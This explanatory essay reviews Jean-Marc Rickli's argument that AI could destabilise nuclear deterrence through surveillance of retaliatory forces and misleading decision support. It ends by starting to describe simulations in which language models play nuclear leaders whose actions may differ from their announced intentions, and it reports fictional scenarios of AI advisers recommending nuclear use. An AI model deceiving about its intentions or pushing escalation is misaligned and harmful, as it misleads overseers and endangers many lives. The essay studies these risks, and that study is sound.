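# Jean-Marc Rickli on artificial intelligence, nuclear deterrence and escalation risks

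## Who is Jean-Marc Rickli, and what does nuclear stability mean in this argument?

Jean-Marc Rickli is a scholar of international security who heads work on global and emerging risks at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a Swiss foundation that trains diplomats, officials and military officers. He contributed a short chapter on artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear deterrence to Boulanin's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), a collection from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Rickli was concerned that AI could make nuclear war more likely even while humans stayed in charge, by changing what each side could find, what information reached its leaders and what it feared from its rivals. Popular worries tend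 to centre on a machine that launches missiles by itself, which Rickli thought unlikely because governments want humans to keep control of the decision.

Rickli told Sievers in *Keynote speech by Jean-Marc Rickli on artificial intelligence* (2025) that he studied mechanical engineering, physics and mathematics, and holds a doctorate in international relations from Oxford. He taught international security at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi, then worked in Qatar for the Department of Defence Studies of King's College London before joining GCSP. There he set up the Polymath Initiative, which trains scientists in global governance so that they can explain new discoveries to policymakers. He describes his field as warfare and his regions as Europe and the Middle East. He came to the subject of nuclear weapons through a debate about conventional ones.

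### From autonomous weapons to nuclear deterrence

That debate took place at the United Nations in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. In April 2015 representatives of 90 countries met there for a week to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without further human intervention. Rickli spoke as an invited expert on 16 April, and Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2015 CCW Meeting of Experts* lists him under King's College London. The other speakers in his session, which covered international security in general, were Monika Chansoria and Michael Horowitz.

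Chertoff (2018), in *Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation*, gives the title of Rickli's paper as *Some Considerations of the Impact of LAWS on International Security: Strategic Stability, Non-State Actors and Future Prospects* (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems), so strategic stability was already among his subjects. But Chertoff reports only its warning that terrorists and other armed groups might acquire such weapons and use them for indiscriminate violence. The delegates' questions also stayed with conventional war. Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, a record for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, notes that China asked Rickli about swarms, Greece about the difficulty of tracing an attack to its perpetrator, and Austria about offensive and defensive uses. The nuclear connection came up elsewhere that week, when the International Committee for Robot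 Arms Control (ICRAC, 2015) told the meeting that swarms of autonomous weapons could destabilise the world "up to and including the nuclear domain".

Few people pursued that idea. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, observed that the effect of autonomous weapons on strategic stability had received little systematic attention compared with the legal and ethical questions. Boulanin (2018), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, argued that the delegates had no mandate to look at nuclear weapons because their treaty covered conventional ones, and that this left "a major blind spot". Rickli returned to the subject in the summer of 2018 with *The Impact of Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability*, a two-page article in UN Special, a magazine for international civil servants in Geneva. He cites it in the SIPRI chapter only for the point that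 an AI arms race would involve many more participants than the nuclear one did, including non-state actors.

To fill the gap, SIPRI held a workshop in Stockholm in May 2018, and most of the essays in the 2019 volume grew out of talks given there. Fourteen experts from Europe, Russia and the United States wrote for it. Several, including Horowitz and Frank Sauer, had taken part in the autonomous weapons debate and were now writing about nuclear strategy. The volume was the first of three regional collections. The second, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), covered East Asia, and the third covered South Asia. The project ended with a general report by Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues (2020), *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*.

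Rickli's contribution is chapter 11 in the printed volume (number 10 in SIPRI's online list, which omits the introduction). In eight pages and 35 notes, he synthesizes published work and reports no interviews, experiments or modelling of his own. His sources vary considerably in authority, from a study by a Pentagon advisory board to technology news sites. On two important points, the meaning of stability and the role of perception, he relies on Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. His older interests also appear in the chapter's later pages, a good part of which concerns the spread of AI weapons to armed groups, with the Islamic State group's drones as the precedent.

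### Why a secure second strike deters

Nuclear powers deter each other by making an attack pointless. Under mutually assured destruction, each of two rivals can destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither gains by starting one. This requires both to have second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. Each fears a disarming first strike, an attack meant to destroy its nuclear forces before it can use them.

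A few surviving weapons can be enough to deter an attack. Suppose a country has 200 warheads, and its rival could destroy 95 per cent of them in a surprise attack. The remaining ten could destroy ten cities, and few leaders would accept that loss for anything they might win. If the rival could count on destroying all 200, it would face no retaliation and would have a reason to attack. The weaker country would then have a reason to attack too, since it could use its weapons only by firing them first. In this way, two governments that both want peace can frighten each other into war. In *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, Lohn and Geist (2018) see something similar in the Cold War, when the superpowers sought the means to strike first, each became convinced that the other might do so, and the chances of accidental nuclear war rose.

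Countries protect their nuclear forces in different ways. A silo is an underground shaft that holds a missile. Its location is known, so it depends on thick concrete, on numbers (the attacker has to hit every silo) and on being able to fire before the enemy's warheads arrive. Bombers are fragile on the ground and sit at known airfields. They survive by taking off in time, with the advantage that their crews can still turn back. Mobile launchers, which are vehicles that carry long-range nuclear missiles, survive by moving and hiding. Ballistic missile submarines, which are nuclear-powered and carry nuclear missiles, do the same under the ocean for weeks at a time.

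Before submarines carried nuclear missiles, Rickli writes, one could at least imagine an attack that caught all of an opponent's bombers and silos. Submarines made deterrence stable, in his view, because only the commander of each boat knew where it was and nobody could hope to destroy them all. He overstates this, since a submarine in port is as exposed as a parked bomber, and a navy with a handful of boats may have only one at sea. But his reasoning is sound, and it explains why so much of his argument concerns detection. Better surveillance would most threaten submarines and mobile launchers, which have little protection besides concealment, whereas a silo's concrete protects it even when the enemy can see it.

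A government that doubts whether its nuclear forces would survive an attack can also adopt launch on warning, a policy of firing its missiles when it detects an attack, before the attack lands. This saves the missiles, but it leaves leaders only minutes to decide and makes a false alarm far more dangerous. Horowitz, in his chapter of Boulanin's volume, thought AI might push countries towards this policy without any change to their nuclear weapons. If AI made conventional war faster, a country unsure of its second strike might fear losing its leadership at the start of a conflict and prepare to fire early.

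### What counts as stability

Rickli's chapter defines strategic stability as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up nuclear forces. Strategists often call the first condition crisis stability and the second arms-race stability, and rivals can have one without the other. Two countries with well-hidden submarines may have no incentive to strike first and still keep adding missiles, each worried that the other will someday find a way round its defences.

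Rickli adds that a credible deterrent is not enough, and that nuclear stability "also requires assurance and reassurance". He does not define these terms, which come from Lohn and Geist. In their account, a country assures its allies by convincing them that it would keep its promise to defend them with nuclear weapons, even at the risk of its own cities. It reassures its adversaries by convincing them that the forces it built for deterrence and to protect allies will not attack them unprovoked. Lohn and Geist point out that these aims often conflict. A more accurate American missile, for example, might comfort Japan but alarm China.

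Other authors define stability differently. In his introduction to the SIPRI volume, Boulanin borrowed a definition from the nuclear analyst Pavel Podvig's article "The myth of strategic stability", in which stability exists when countries are confident that their adversaries could not undermine their nuclear deterrent by nuclear, conventional, cyber or other means. A 2026 roundtable in the Texas National Security Review, *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes stability as a situation in which rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict.

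The choice of definition affects how much Rickli has to prove. If AI led two rivals to build more missiles but left every submarine hidden, Rickli would count that as a loss of stability, but stability could be intact by the roundtable's definition. Rickli's broader wording makes it easier to conclude that AI is destabilising, since a new arms programme is enough. Boulanin's wording, which stresses confidence, arguably suits Rickli's argument better than his own, because a government can lose confidence in a force that is actually safe, and Rickli thinks much of the danger comes from this loss of confidence.

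### Inadvertent and accidental escalation

A conflict escalates when it grows in violence or scope. Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side misreads the other's deliberate actions, or when those actions have effects that the side taking them did not intend. Accidental escalation results from a malfunction, an error or an unauthorised act.

Suppose a country bombs a radar station to protect its aircraft, unaware that the enemy also uses the radar to watch for nuclear missiles. If the enemy mistook the raid for the start of a nuclear attack and responded, the escalation would be inadvertent. Johnson, in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses "inadvertent escalation" for dangers of this kind, which he traces to the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear weapons. Escalation would instead be accidental if a software fault filled a warning screen with missiles that do not exist and an officer fired in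 response.

Rickli uses the terms "inadvertent" and "accidental" escalation without defining either, and he applies them to much the same event. He writes that nobody can rule out inadvertent escalation if an algorithm misrepresents a situation. A page later he writes that accidental escalation, caused by incorrect information from an algorithm, is far more likely than a war started by a fully automated launch system. His case falls somewhere between the two, since software produces an error and a person then acts on it deliberately. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. Better testing can reduce software faults, but not the risk that the other side misunderstands an air raid that goes exactly to plan. Reducing that risk requires governments to know which of an enemy's systems serve its nuclear forces and to have some way of talking to each other in a crisis.

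Rickli argues that autonomous vehicles and sensor fusion, which combines data from many kinds of sensor to find what no single one shows clearly, could expose retaliatory forces, or appear to. Decision-support systems, which analyse information and recommend actions to a human, could mislead leaders and leave them less time to think. Believing that a rival's AI can do such things may be destabilising even when the belief is wrong, and Rickli considers this the biggest current challenge that AI poses to stable deterrence. He also expects an AI arms race that will draw in armed groups as well as states, and he urges the nuclear powers to be clear and accurate with one another about what their AI can do.

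## Could AI surveillance expose the forces meant to retaliate?

In the SIPRI volume, Rickli says AI would destabilise deterrence "in the short term" mainly by exposing retaliatory forces. In his account, deterrence has been stable because nobody could find every missile submarine. Autonomous underwater vehicles that follow submarines, combined with sensor fusion, may let a rival find them. Sensor fusion could also help locate missiles in silos, on aircraft and on trucks, and Rickli singles out mobile launchers as especially threatened. A government that could find and destroy all these forces would be tempted to strike first.

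Rickli qualifies this by conceding that the technology is "not yet mature", which fits poorly with "in the short term". He also writes that AI will make "or appear to make" retaliatory forces less likely to survive, so the exposure need not be real. He doesn't give a date or estimate how likely any of this is. His sources are also thin. He quotes a magazine article on the threat to mobile launchers, and one of his two sources on hunting submarines is a policy paper about whether America should replace its land-based missiles.

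Others raised the same worry, usually with more caution. Lohn and Geist, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, had written only that better predictions from many sensors might make countries fear for their missiles and submarines. Frank Sauer, in his chapter of the SIPRI volume, gave the example of Sea Hunter, an uncrewed ship the US Navy was testing that might one day pursue ballistic missile submarines. But he added that experts hotly debated whether such systems would ever make the oceans "transparent".

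### Submarine tracking in the Cold War

Rickli cites a talk by Admiral Sir Mark Stanhope, who led the Royal Navy from 2009 to 2013, for the claim that submarines stabilised deterrence. The claim fits British and American submarines better than Soviet ones. The US Navy was the first to notice that early nuclear submarines made continuous machinery noise. According to CSBA, an American defence think tank, the navy quietened its own boats, laid a network of listening devices off its coast and at narrow passages, and trailed Soviet submarines from the early 1960s to the late 1970s. *The Third Battle* (Cote, 2000), a history of this contest, calls the years from 1960 to 1980 the "Happy Time" for American submarine hunters.

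In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argued from such evidence that scholars had greatly exaggerated how hard it is to gather intelligence on submarines and mobile missiles. The United States had spent heavily on the problem during and after the Cold War, with important successes. They concluded that second-strike forces had been "far more vulnerable than most analysts are willing to credit".

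Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised Long and Green's research but expected critics to object to how often they used words such as "likely" and "could have" when describing what American intelligence achieved. Long and Green warned readers not to confuse their claims with stronger ones. The Submarine Force Museum in Connecticut records that Soviet missile submarines sometimes reached the Atlantic and Pacific undetected, and that American boats sometimes lost submarines they were trailing. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that the American advantage was real but never came close to allowing a disarming first strike.

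The advantage also faded. Cote calls the 1980s a period of "Acoustic Parity", and by then the Soviet navy was keeping its missile submarines in "bastions", defended waters near home. The Americans planned to follow them there. *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy* (Ford and Rosenberg, 2005) describes how the US Navy's strategy in that decade explicitly targeted these submarines to put pressure on Moscow in a crisis or early in a war.

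So Rickli's history is oversimplified. Going to sea did not by itself make a nuclear force safe, and governments were hunting each other's submarines long before AI could help them. This history also weakens his conclusion, because the United States tracked Soviet submarines well for some twenty years and did not attack. One case proves little, and Washington had many reasons for restraint. But the Soviet Union also had missiles on land, and the Americans could never be sure of finding every submarine. Exposing part of a fleet for part of the time is far from enough to rule out retaliation.

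### The Trident cyber study

Rickli mentions one earlier challenge to the idea that submarines are safe. He writes that a 2017 study "demonstrated" that Britain's Trident submarines were not immune to hacking. Abaimov and Ingram (2017) wrote the study, *Hacking UK Trident*, for the British American Security Information Council, a London think tank that favours disarmament. Trident is Britain's only nuclear weapon system and has four submarines, each of which then carried forty warheads on patrol.

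Officials had sometimes answered concerns about hacking by pointing out that the submarines are not connected to the internet. Abaimov and Ingram agreed that this severely limits what a remote hacker could do in real time, but argued that the submarines are still vulnerable because an attacker could plant malicious code when they are built or refitted, or when their software is updated. They thought only a state or an exceptionally well-resourced group could do this. They judged the danger real and impossible to eliminate, though constant protection could reduce it.

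Abaimov and Ingram reasoned from public documents about where weaknesses might lie, without hacking anything, and wrote that their conclusions were not "final or definitive", so "demonstrated" is too strong a word for their findings. They were also mostly concerned with sabotage, which could leave a submarine unable to fire even if it stayed hidden, whereas Rickli describes the danger of submarines being found. The study does support his broader point about confidence, because Abaimov and Ingram expected new cyber techniques to make governments less sure of their submarine patrols. Such doubts could create further risks, since Horowitz (2026) argues that states less confident in their second strike are more likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways.

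Cyberattack may now be the more promising way to use AI against a nuclear force. Winter-Levy considers it the most plausible way for AI to weaken a rival's nuclear command and communications, and also the hardest to assess. But an attacker could not test its code on the real networks, because the victim might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear attack. A simulation would be only as good as the attacker's knowledge of some of the world's most secret systems.

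### How sure would an attacker have to be?

An example with invented numbers helps show what Rickli's argument requires. Suppose a country has four submarines at sea, and its rival has a 0.9 probability of finding each one. If the searches are independent, so that finding one boat makes it no easier to find the others, the probability of finding all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. At least one submarine survives in the remaining 34 per cent of cases. If the boats were like Britain's, the rival would have about a one-in-three chance of facing forty warheads.

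If the probability of finding each of four boats is 0.5, at least one survives 94 per cent of the time. To be 99 per cent sure of finding all four, the attacker would need a probability of about 0.9975 for each. Better sensors can therefore greatly improve an attacker's chances and still leave an attack very risky.

Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because submarines of one class share a design, make similar noises and hide in similar waters. A method that reveals one may well reveal them all. In the extreme case, a single sensing breakthrough either works against the whole fleet or fails against all of it. If it has a 0.9 probability of working, each boat still faces a 0.9 risk, but the chance that at least one survives falls from 34 per cent to 10 per cent.

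| Probability of finding each submarine | At least one of four survives, if searches are independent | At least one of four survives, if one breakthrough decides everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 94% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 34% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 4% | 1% |

Real cases would fall between the two columns, but the second is the better guide to what Rickli fears, which is a general advance in surveillance rather than a run of lucky searches. The second column also shows why a small navy should worry more than a large one about variety. Four boats that all depend on the same kind of quietness may offer little more protection than one, and a country with a single boat on patrol already has only that much.

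An attacker would also need to know that its breakthrough had worked. Tracking the submarines for months in peacetime could give it some confidence, but their crews might behave differently in a crisis, and some of the objects it tracked might be decoys.

### Why submarines still look hard to find

In their joint 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former director for technology and national security at the White House, doubt that AI will end nuclear deterrence. Much of their case rests on the physical difficulty of finding submarines. The oceans are enormous, and seawater blocks radar, so searchers depend largely on sound. Submarines are becoming quieter while shipping makes the sea noisier. AI can combine faint signals from many instruments, but it cannot recover signals the instruments never received.

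They also argue that a defending navy can jam an opponent's sensors, fool them with a loudspeaker that plays recordings of a submarine, or sabotage devices that a rival has placed in nearby waters. The attacker would have to destroy all the submarines, mobile launchers and silos within minutes or hours, in an operation that it can never rehearse. Killing the enemy's leaders would not be enough to prevent a response either, since British submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed.

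Specialists in submarine warfare have reached similar conclusions. In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) argues that new technology is more likely to protect missile submarines than to threaten them, and expects them to remain reliable for at least twenty years. Sensors and underwater drones are easier to install and maintain close to home than in a distant ocean, so the side defending its submarines can use the same technology sooner and more cheaply. There are also fewer attack submarines to hunt missile submarines. The United States had 96 nuclear-powered attack submarines in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985, and 50 in its whole navy by late 2022.

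Stefanick also shows that Rickli's argument needs to distinguish between countries' submarines. American boats can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russian and Chinese boats are easier to detect and leave from ports near American allies, so they tend to stay in defended waters close to home. If AI did expose a fleet, theirs would probably be more at risk than America's.

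Eli Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), examined AI alongside quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. Sanchez found that only the use of AI to process sonar recordings offered a real improvement in detection, and an incremental one, and that none of the technologies posed a meaningful near-term threat to submarines that can survive today. These findings, published seven years after Rickli wrote, count against the claim that AI would expose such submarines "in the short term", but they are compatible with the claim that AI might appear to do so.

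Some analysts remain worried. *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*, an article from the Center for Maritime Strategy, warns that thousands of uncrewed vessels could one day make American missile submarines vulnerable. Shanahan, a retired American general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate submerged submarines reliably could erode confidence in retaliation. Both warnings are conditional, and Stefanick and Sanchez, who examine whether the conditions are likely to be met, have the stronger evidence for now.

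AI could even make these forces easier to hide. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports an argument by Edward Geist, whose earlier work Rickli relied on, that AI may improve military deception and act as a "fog of war machine", which would help deterrence hold.

### Mobile launchers and bombers

Rickli's concern about mobile launchers is better supported. AI is already good at tasks like finding a truck in a large collection of images. Winter-Levy points out that the United States probably collects more data than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, where anyone can photograph them. AI could shrink the area an attacker would have to search and then bombard, perhaps by orders of magnitude. This particularly concerns Russia and China, because the United States has no road-mobile launchers.

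Yet the defender has cheap countermeasures. Lalwani lists netting over roads, decoy vehicles, and short journeys at night or under cloud. None of these requires advanced AI. Having more launchers also helps. If an attacker had a 0.99 probability of finding each of 100 launchers, and the searches were independent, it would find all of them only 37 per cent of the time.

In a 2025 operation known as "Spiderweb", Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and struck Russian strategic bombers at their airfields. Rickli discussed the attack in an interview with Sievers as an example of AI in navigation. The drones carried an algorithm that could take over the steering if jamming cut the link to their pilots. Rickli drew no conclusion about nuclear deterrence in that interview.

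The essay *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, on the website Kritik Bakış, stresses that Moscow had long said a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, attacked Russian bombers with drones anyway. This shows that cheap conventional drones can damage part of a nuclear force, and that a nuclear threat may not prevent such an attack. But the attack is poor evidence for Rickli's argument about surveillance. The bombers were parked in the open at known bases, so nobody needed AI to find them, and Russia's submarines and land-based missiles could still retaliate.

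### What a large lead in AI might change

Most of the reassuring arguments assume that defenders have time to respond. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) questions this. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that cost, rather than physics, has made disarming first strikes impractical. In his view, by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the intellectual work of designing and producing military equipment and cut its price to a tenth. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford projects that now look absurd, such as dense networks of satellites and underwater drones to watch the oceans, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

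His argument depends on what each side has to spend relative to the other. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence loses because the attacker can always add missiles more cheaply. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while a missile still cost $1 million, the defence would have the advantage. The weaker country could build more submarines and launchers, but it would still pay more for each one than its rival paid to defeat it.

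Interceptors would reduce the need for a first strike to destroy every weapon. In the illustration above, one surviving submarine could still launch forty warheads, but a country that expected to shoot down most of them might accept that risk. Winter-Levy explains that strategists already disagree about how successful a first strike must be to be worthwhile. Most academics in the field think that destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal would be pointless, since the remainder would still devastate the attacker. The American government has long held that limiting the damage is worthwhile, and that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Rickli writes as though a first strike becomes tempting only once retaliation has been ruled out, but on the government's view it could become tempting earlier.

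Pimpale's evidence is weakest on tracking submarines, the part that matters most to Rickli's argument. He bases his forecast of falling costs largely on aerospace, including the accounts of two rocket-launch companies, and says much less about the sea. He accepts that only underwater drones could track submarines continuously, and that these drones still struggle to operate by themselves. Missile defence also has a long way to go. Winter-Levy mentions talk of spending about $3.5 trillion over twenty years on an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a tenfold saving would not make such a system reliable, or let a president know whether it would work the first time.

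Still, neither Winter-Levy nor Lalwani rules out a dangerous gap. Winter-Levy thinks the danger depends on whether AI gives one country an advantage faster than others can adapt. If it does, an arsenal may be exposed for a time, as Soviet submarines partly were for some years of the Cold War. Rivals would at least see large construction projects and have time to react to new satellites or fields of undersea sensors. But they might never notice if the United States got better at analysing intelligence it was already collecting. To act on that analysis, though, an American president would still have to risk the country's cities on software that nobody had tested in a nuclear war.

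## How could AI advice lead to nuclear escalation that nobody intended?

Even if every submarine stayed hidden, AI could endanger deterrence by misleading the people who control the weapons. In the SIPRI volume, Rickli describes how this might happen. Software processes data in milliseconds, so armed forces have good reason to let it sort their intelligence. An officer or a president then decides based on what it selected, and may not notice how the selection influenced them. Nobody can retrace how the software reached its answer, so in practice decision-makers have to trust it. But it reproduces any biases in its data. If it misrepresents a situation and someone acts on the error, a conflict can escalate even though nobody wanted it to.

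Suppose a warning system was trained on years of peacetime data, in which a rival's mobile launchers rarely left their bases. In a crisis, the rival moves them into the countryside only to protect them. The system has no comparable case in its data and rates an attack as likely. A second program recommends putting bombers on alert, and the president agrees. The rival sees the bombers and concludes that its fears were justified, although both sides thought they were being careful.

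Unintended escalation from AI advice requires only an ordinary fault in the system and a person who believes the resulting advice, which helps explain why Rickli considers it far more likely than a fully automated launch. He doesn't estimate either probability, and he writes that the risk will matter "if nuclear systems are ever equipped with machine learning algorithms".

Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer argue in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, a June 2025 SIPRI paper, that AI could lead to nuclear escalation even if it is used only in conventional systems. Nuclear and conventional forces often share satellites, command centres and missiles, so an attack on one can look like an attack on the other. Software that only summarises a situation, without recommending anything, can also push its users towards escalation by what it leaves out or how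 it words the rest.

### How strong are the links?

Rickli's evidence for these steps is uneven. He says "several recent studies" show that software outperforms people once it has learned a task, but cites only an article about an AI that beat 20 corporate lawyers. His description of AI as a black box is too broad. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) distinguishes rules-based systems, which follow the same explicit logic every time, from neural networks, which find patterns in data in ways that are hard to explain. Only neural networks fit Rickli's description, though they are behind most recent progress in AI.

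The claim that operators end up trusting the machine has better support. Researchers call the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it "automation bias". As Messmer notes, American Patriot missile batteries shot down several friendly aircraft in 2003 despite human supervision. According to SIPRI's 2025 paper, even people who fully understand a system may fail to check its answers because they have too little time or too much data. If so, making AI explainable would solve only part of the problem.

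### Project Maven and the Cyber Grand Challenge

Rickli's main example of AI entering military decisions is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to recognise objects in drone video. It was meant to help counterinsurgency troops process data two or three times faster. According to a footnote in his chapter, the project was due to end in 2019 after employees of Google, which was developing the software, protested.

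Maven continued after Google's part in it ended. The Intercept (2019) reported that Google had decided to let its contract expire in March of that year. Palantir, a data analytics company, took over as the main contractor. The ceiling on its Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

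On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record", which gives it stable funding. DefenseScoop (2026) obtained the memo, and its article *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) gives the deadline as the end of the fiscal year. Every American combatant command was already using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). One of those commands runs the nuclear forces, but its use of Maven would not by itself make Maven part of decisions about nuclear weapons.

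Rickli's main text has held up better than his footnote. He noted that Maven's software was built on a freely available Google library, which made it hard for Google to restrict its use, and he quoted a journalist who said the Pentagon could go on refining the algorithm "as it chooses". But he expected traditional armed forces to dislike unpredictable technology, and thought less conventional organisations would be the first to put machine learning into weapons. Maven suggests that this dislike is weaker when the software only advises.

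Rickli uses the Cyber Grand Challenge, a 2016 hacking contest between autonomous programs, to show how strangely such systems can fail. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, organised the contest. In his account, one program stopped halfway through, and another repaired some damage but crippled the machine it was supposed to protect. He compares such failures to flash crashes, the sudden market collapses that trading algorithms can cause.

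The contest is a poor match for Rickli's argument because the programs acted by themselves. That makes it a better example of the automated launch he thinks unlikely than of the mistaken advice that worries him more. Everyone can also see when a program cripples its own machine, but people may not be able to tell bad advice from good.

### How long does a leader have to decide?

Rickli expects hypersonic missiles to make matters worse. He writes that, together with "AI advisers" that assess a nuclear threat and plan a response, they could drastically shorten the time for deciding how to respond to an attack from around 30 minutes. He takes that figure from a 2018 CNBC report about the views of America's top nuclear commander.

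A land-based missile takes roughly thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, but a leader has much less time than that to decide how to respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that warning centres need eight minutes to detect and confirm an attack, aides need four to reach the president, and crews need eight to receive an order and launch. The president would then have ten minutes to decide. If the missile came from a nearby submarine and took only fifteen minutes, the president would have no time to decide.

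Rickli mistakes flight time for decision time, so leaders would have even less time to decide than he suggests. But the deadline applies only to a government that relies on launch on warning. A president who trusts that the country's submarines would survive a strike can wait to confirm an attack before responding. According to the SIPRI paper, Russia and the United States keep missiles ready to launch within minutes, while France has no such policy, and China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime.

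Long-range ballistic missiles already travel at more than five times the speed of sound. Newer hypersonic gliding weapons fly lower and can change course. Their targets are therefore harder to predict, and ground radar detects them later, so they reduce warning time more than flight time.

An AI adviser could leave a leader with less time to decide, even though software cannot speed up a missile in flight and faster analysis ought to leave more time for thought. Johnson (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, that if both sides use AI to fight faster, each has to respond sooner to the other's moves. A crisis can then move too fast for diplomats to keep up, long before anyone launches a nuclear missile.

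Johnson illustrates this with two fictional wars over Taiwan. In one, a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with a Chinese uncrewed vessel. China's software classifies the collision as a provocation and recommends countermeasures, Taiwan's software responds by deploying missile batteries, and a limited nuclear exchange follows within 48 hours. In the other, an American ship's AI misidentifies a reconnaissance flight by Chinese drones as an attack and destroys several of them. Chinese software recommends a nuclear demonstration, which goes ahead before humans fully understand what is happening.

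The stories show how errors could build on each other, but they don't show that this is likely. Both depend on machines acting by themselves at crucial moments, so they come close to the automated war that Rickli thinks improbable. In the first story, Johnson also doesn't explain who exchanges nuclear weapons with China, since Taiwan has none.

### Why an alarm would probably be false

Even an excellent warning system can produce mostly false alarms, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of an attack at any given check is one in a million, and that the system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm once in every 10,000 checks without one. In 100 million checks there would be about 100 attacks. The system would catch 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would indicate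 a real attack.

The answer depends heavily on how likely an attack seemed beforehand:

| Chance of an attack before the alarm | Chance the alarm is real, with one false alarm in 10,000 checks | Chance the alarm is real, with one false alarm in 100,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 1% | 9% |
| One in 10,000 | 50% | 91% |
| One in 1,000 | 91% | 99% |

Biased advice could do the most damage by changing how leaders interpret an alarm. If software that monitors a rival's intentions persuaded a president that the chance of war had risen from one in a million to one in a thousand, an alarm that would have seemed almost certainly false would now seem probably real, even though the sensors were just as accurate as before.

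In the first case in the table, a second alarm from an independent system of the same quality would raise the chance that the attack is real from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. But two systems that learned from the same data may make the same mistake, and then the second alarm adds almost no information. SIPRI's 2025 paper recommends checking information against several sources and systems, which protects a government only if their faults differ.

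On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer monitoring it, doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five, and he knew the system was new, so he correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

Nazir and Imtiaz argue in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that Petrov could overrule his warning system because he understood how it might fail, whereas an official could not work out why a neural network rated an attack as 94 per cent likely. They are partly right, but two of Petrov's best reasons for doubting the alarm were that it showed only five missiles and that the system had a short record. He did not need to know how the system worked internally to consider either, and neither would an official advised by an opaque AI. The greater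 danger is an AI that also gives a plausible explanation for why an enemy might launch only five missiles.

### Forged data

An enemy could also cause errors deliberately. Rickli thinks the risk of escalation would grow if adversaries could feed a system forged data, or learn enough about how it works to make it misclassify what its sensors detect. The SIPRI paper also describes machine learning as particularly vulnerable to such interference, and notes that an attack might instead disable a system at the worst moment.

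Neither discusses how a government would gain from faking a nuclear attack. A government that did so would risk provoking a real attack on itself, so it has more reason to hide a missile from its enemy's sensors than to fake one. This risk would be less of a deterrent to a third party that wanted two nuclear powers to fight.

Forgeries can also deceive people. Frank Sauer warned in the SIPRI volume that fake videos could add to the danger of misperception in a nuclear crisis, and that armed groups as well as states could make them. Nazir and Imtiaz report that during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media, alongside fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields. The conflict did not turn nuclear, but it is more relevant evidence than a hacking contest because it was a real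 crisis between nuclear powers.

### Language models in simulated crises

Rickli wrote before chatbots could discuss strategy, but researchers can now put language models in a simulated nuclear crisis and record their choices. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. In every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

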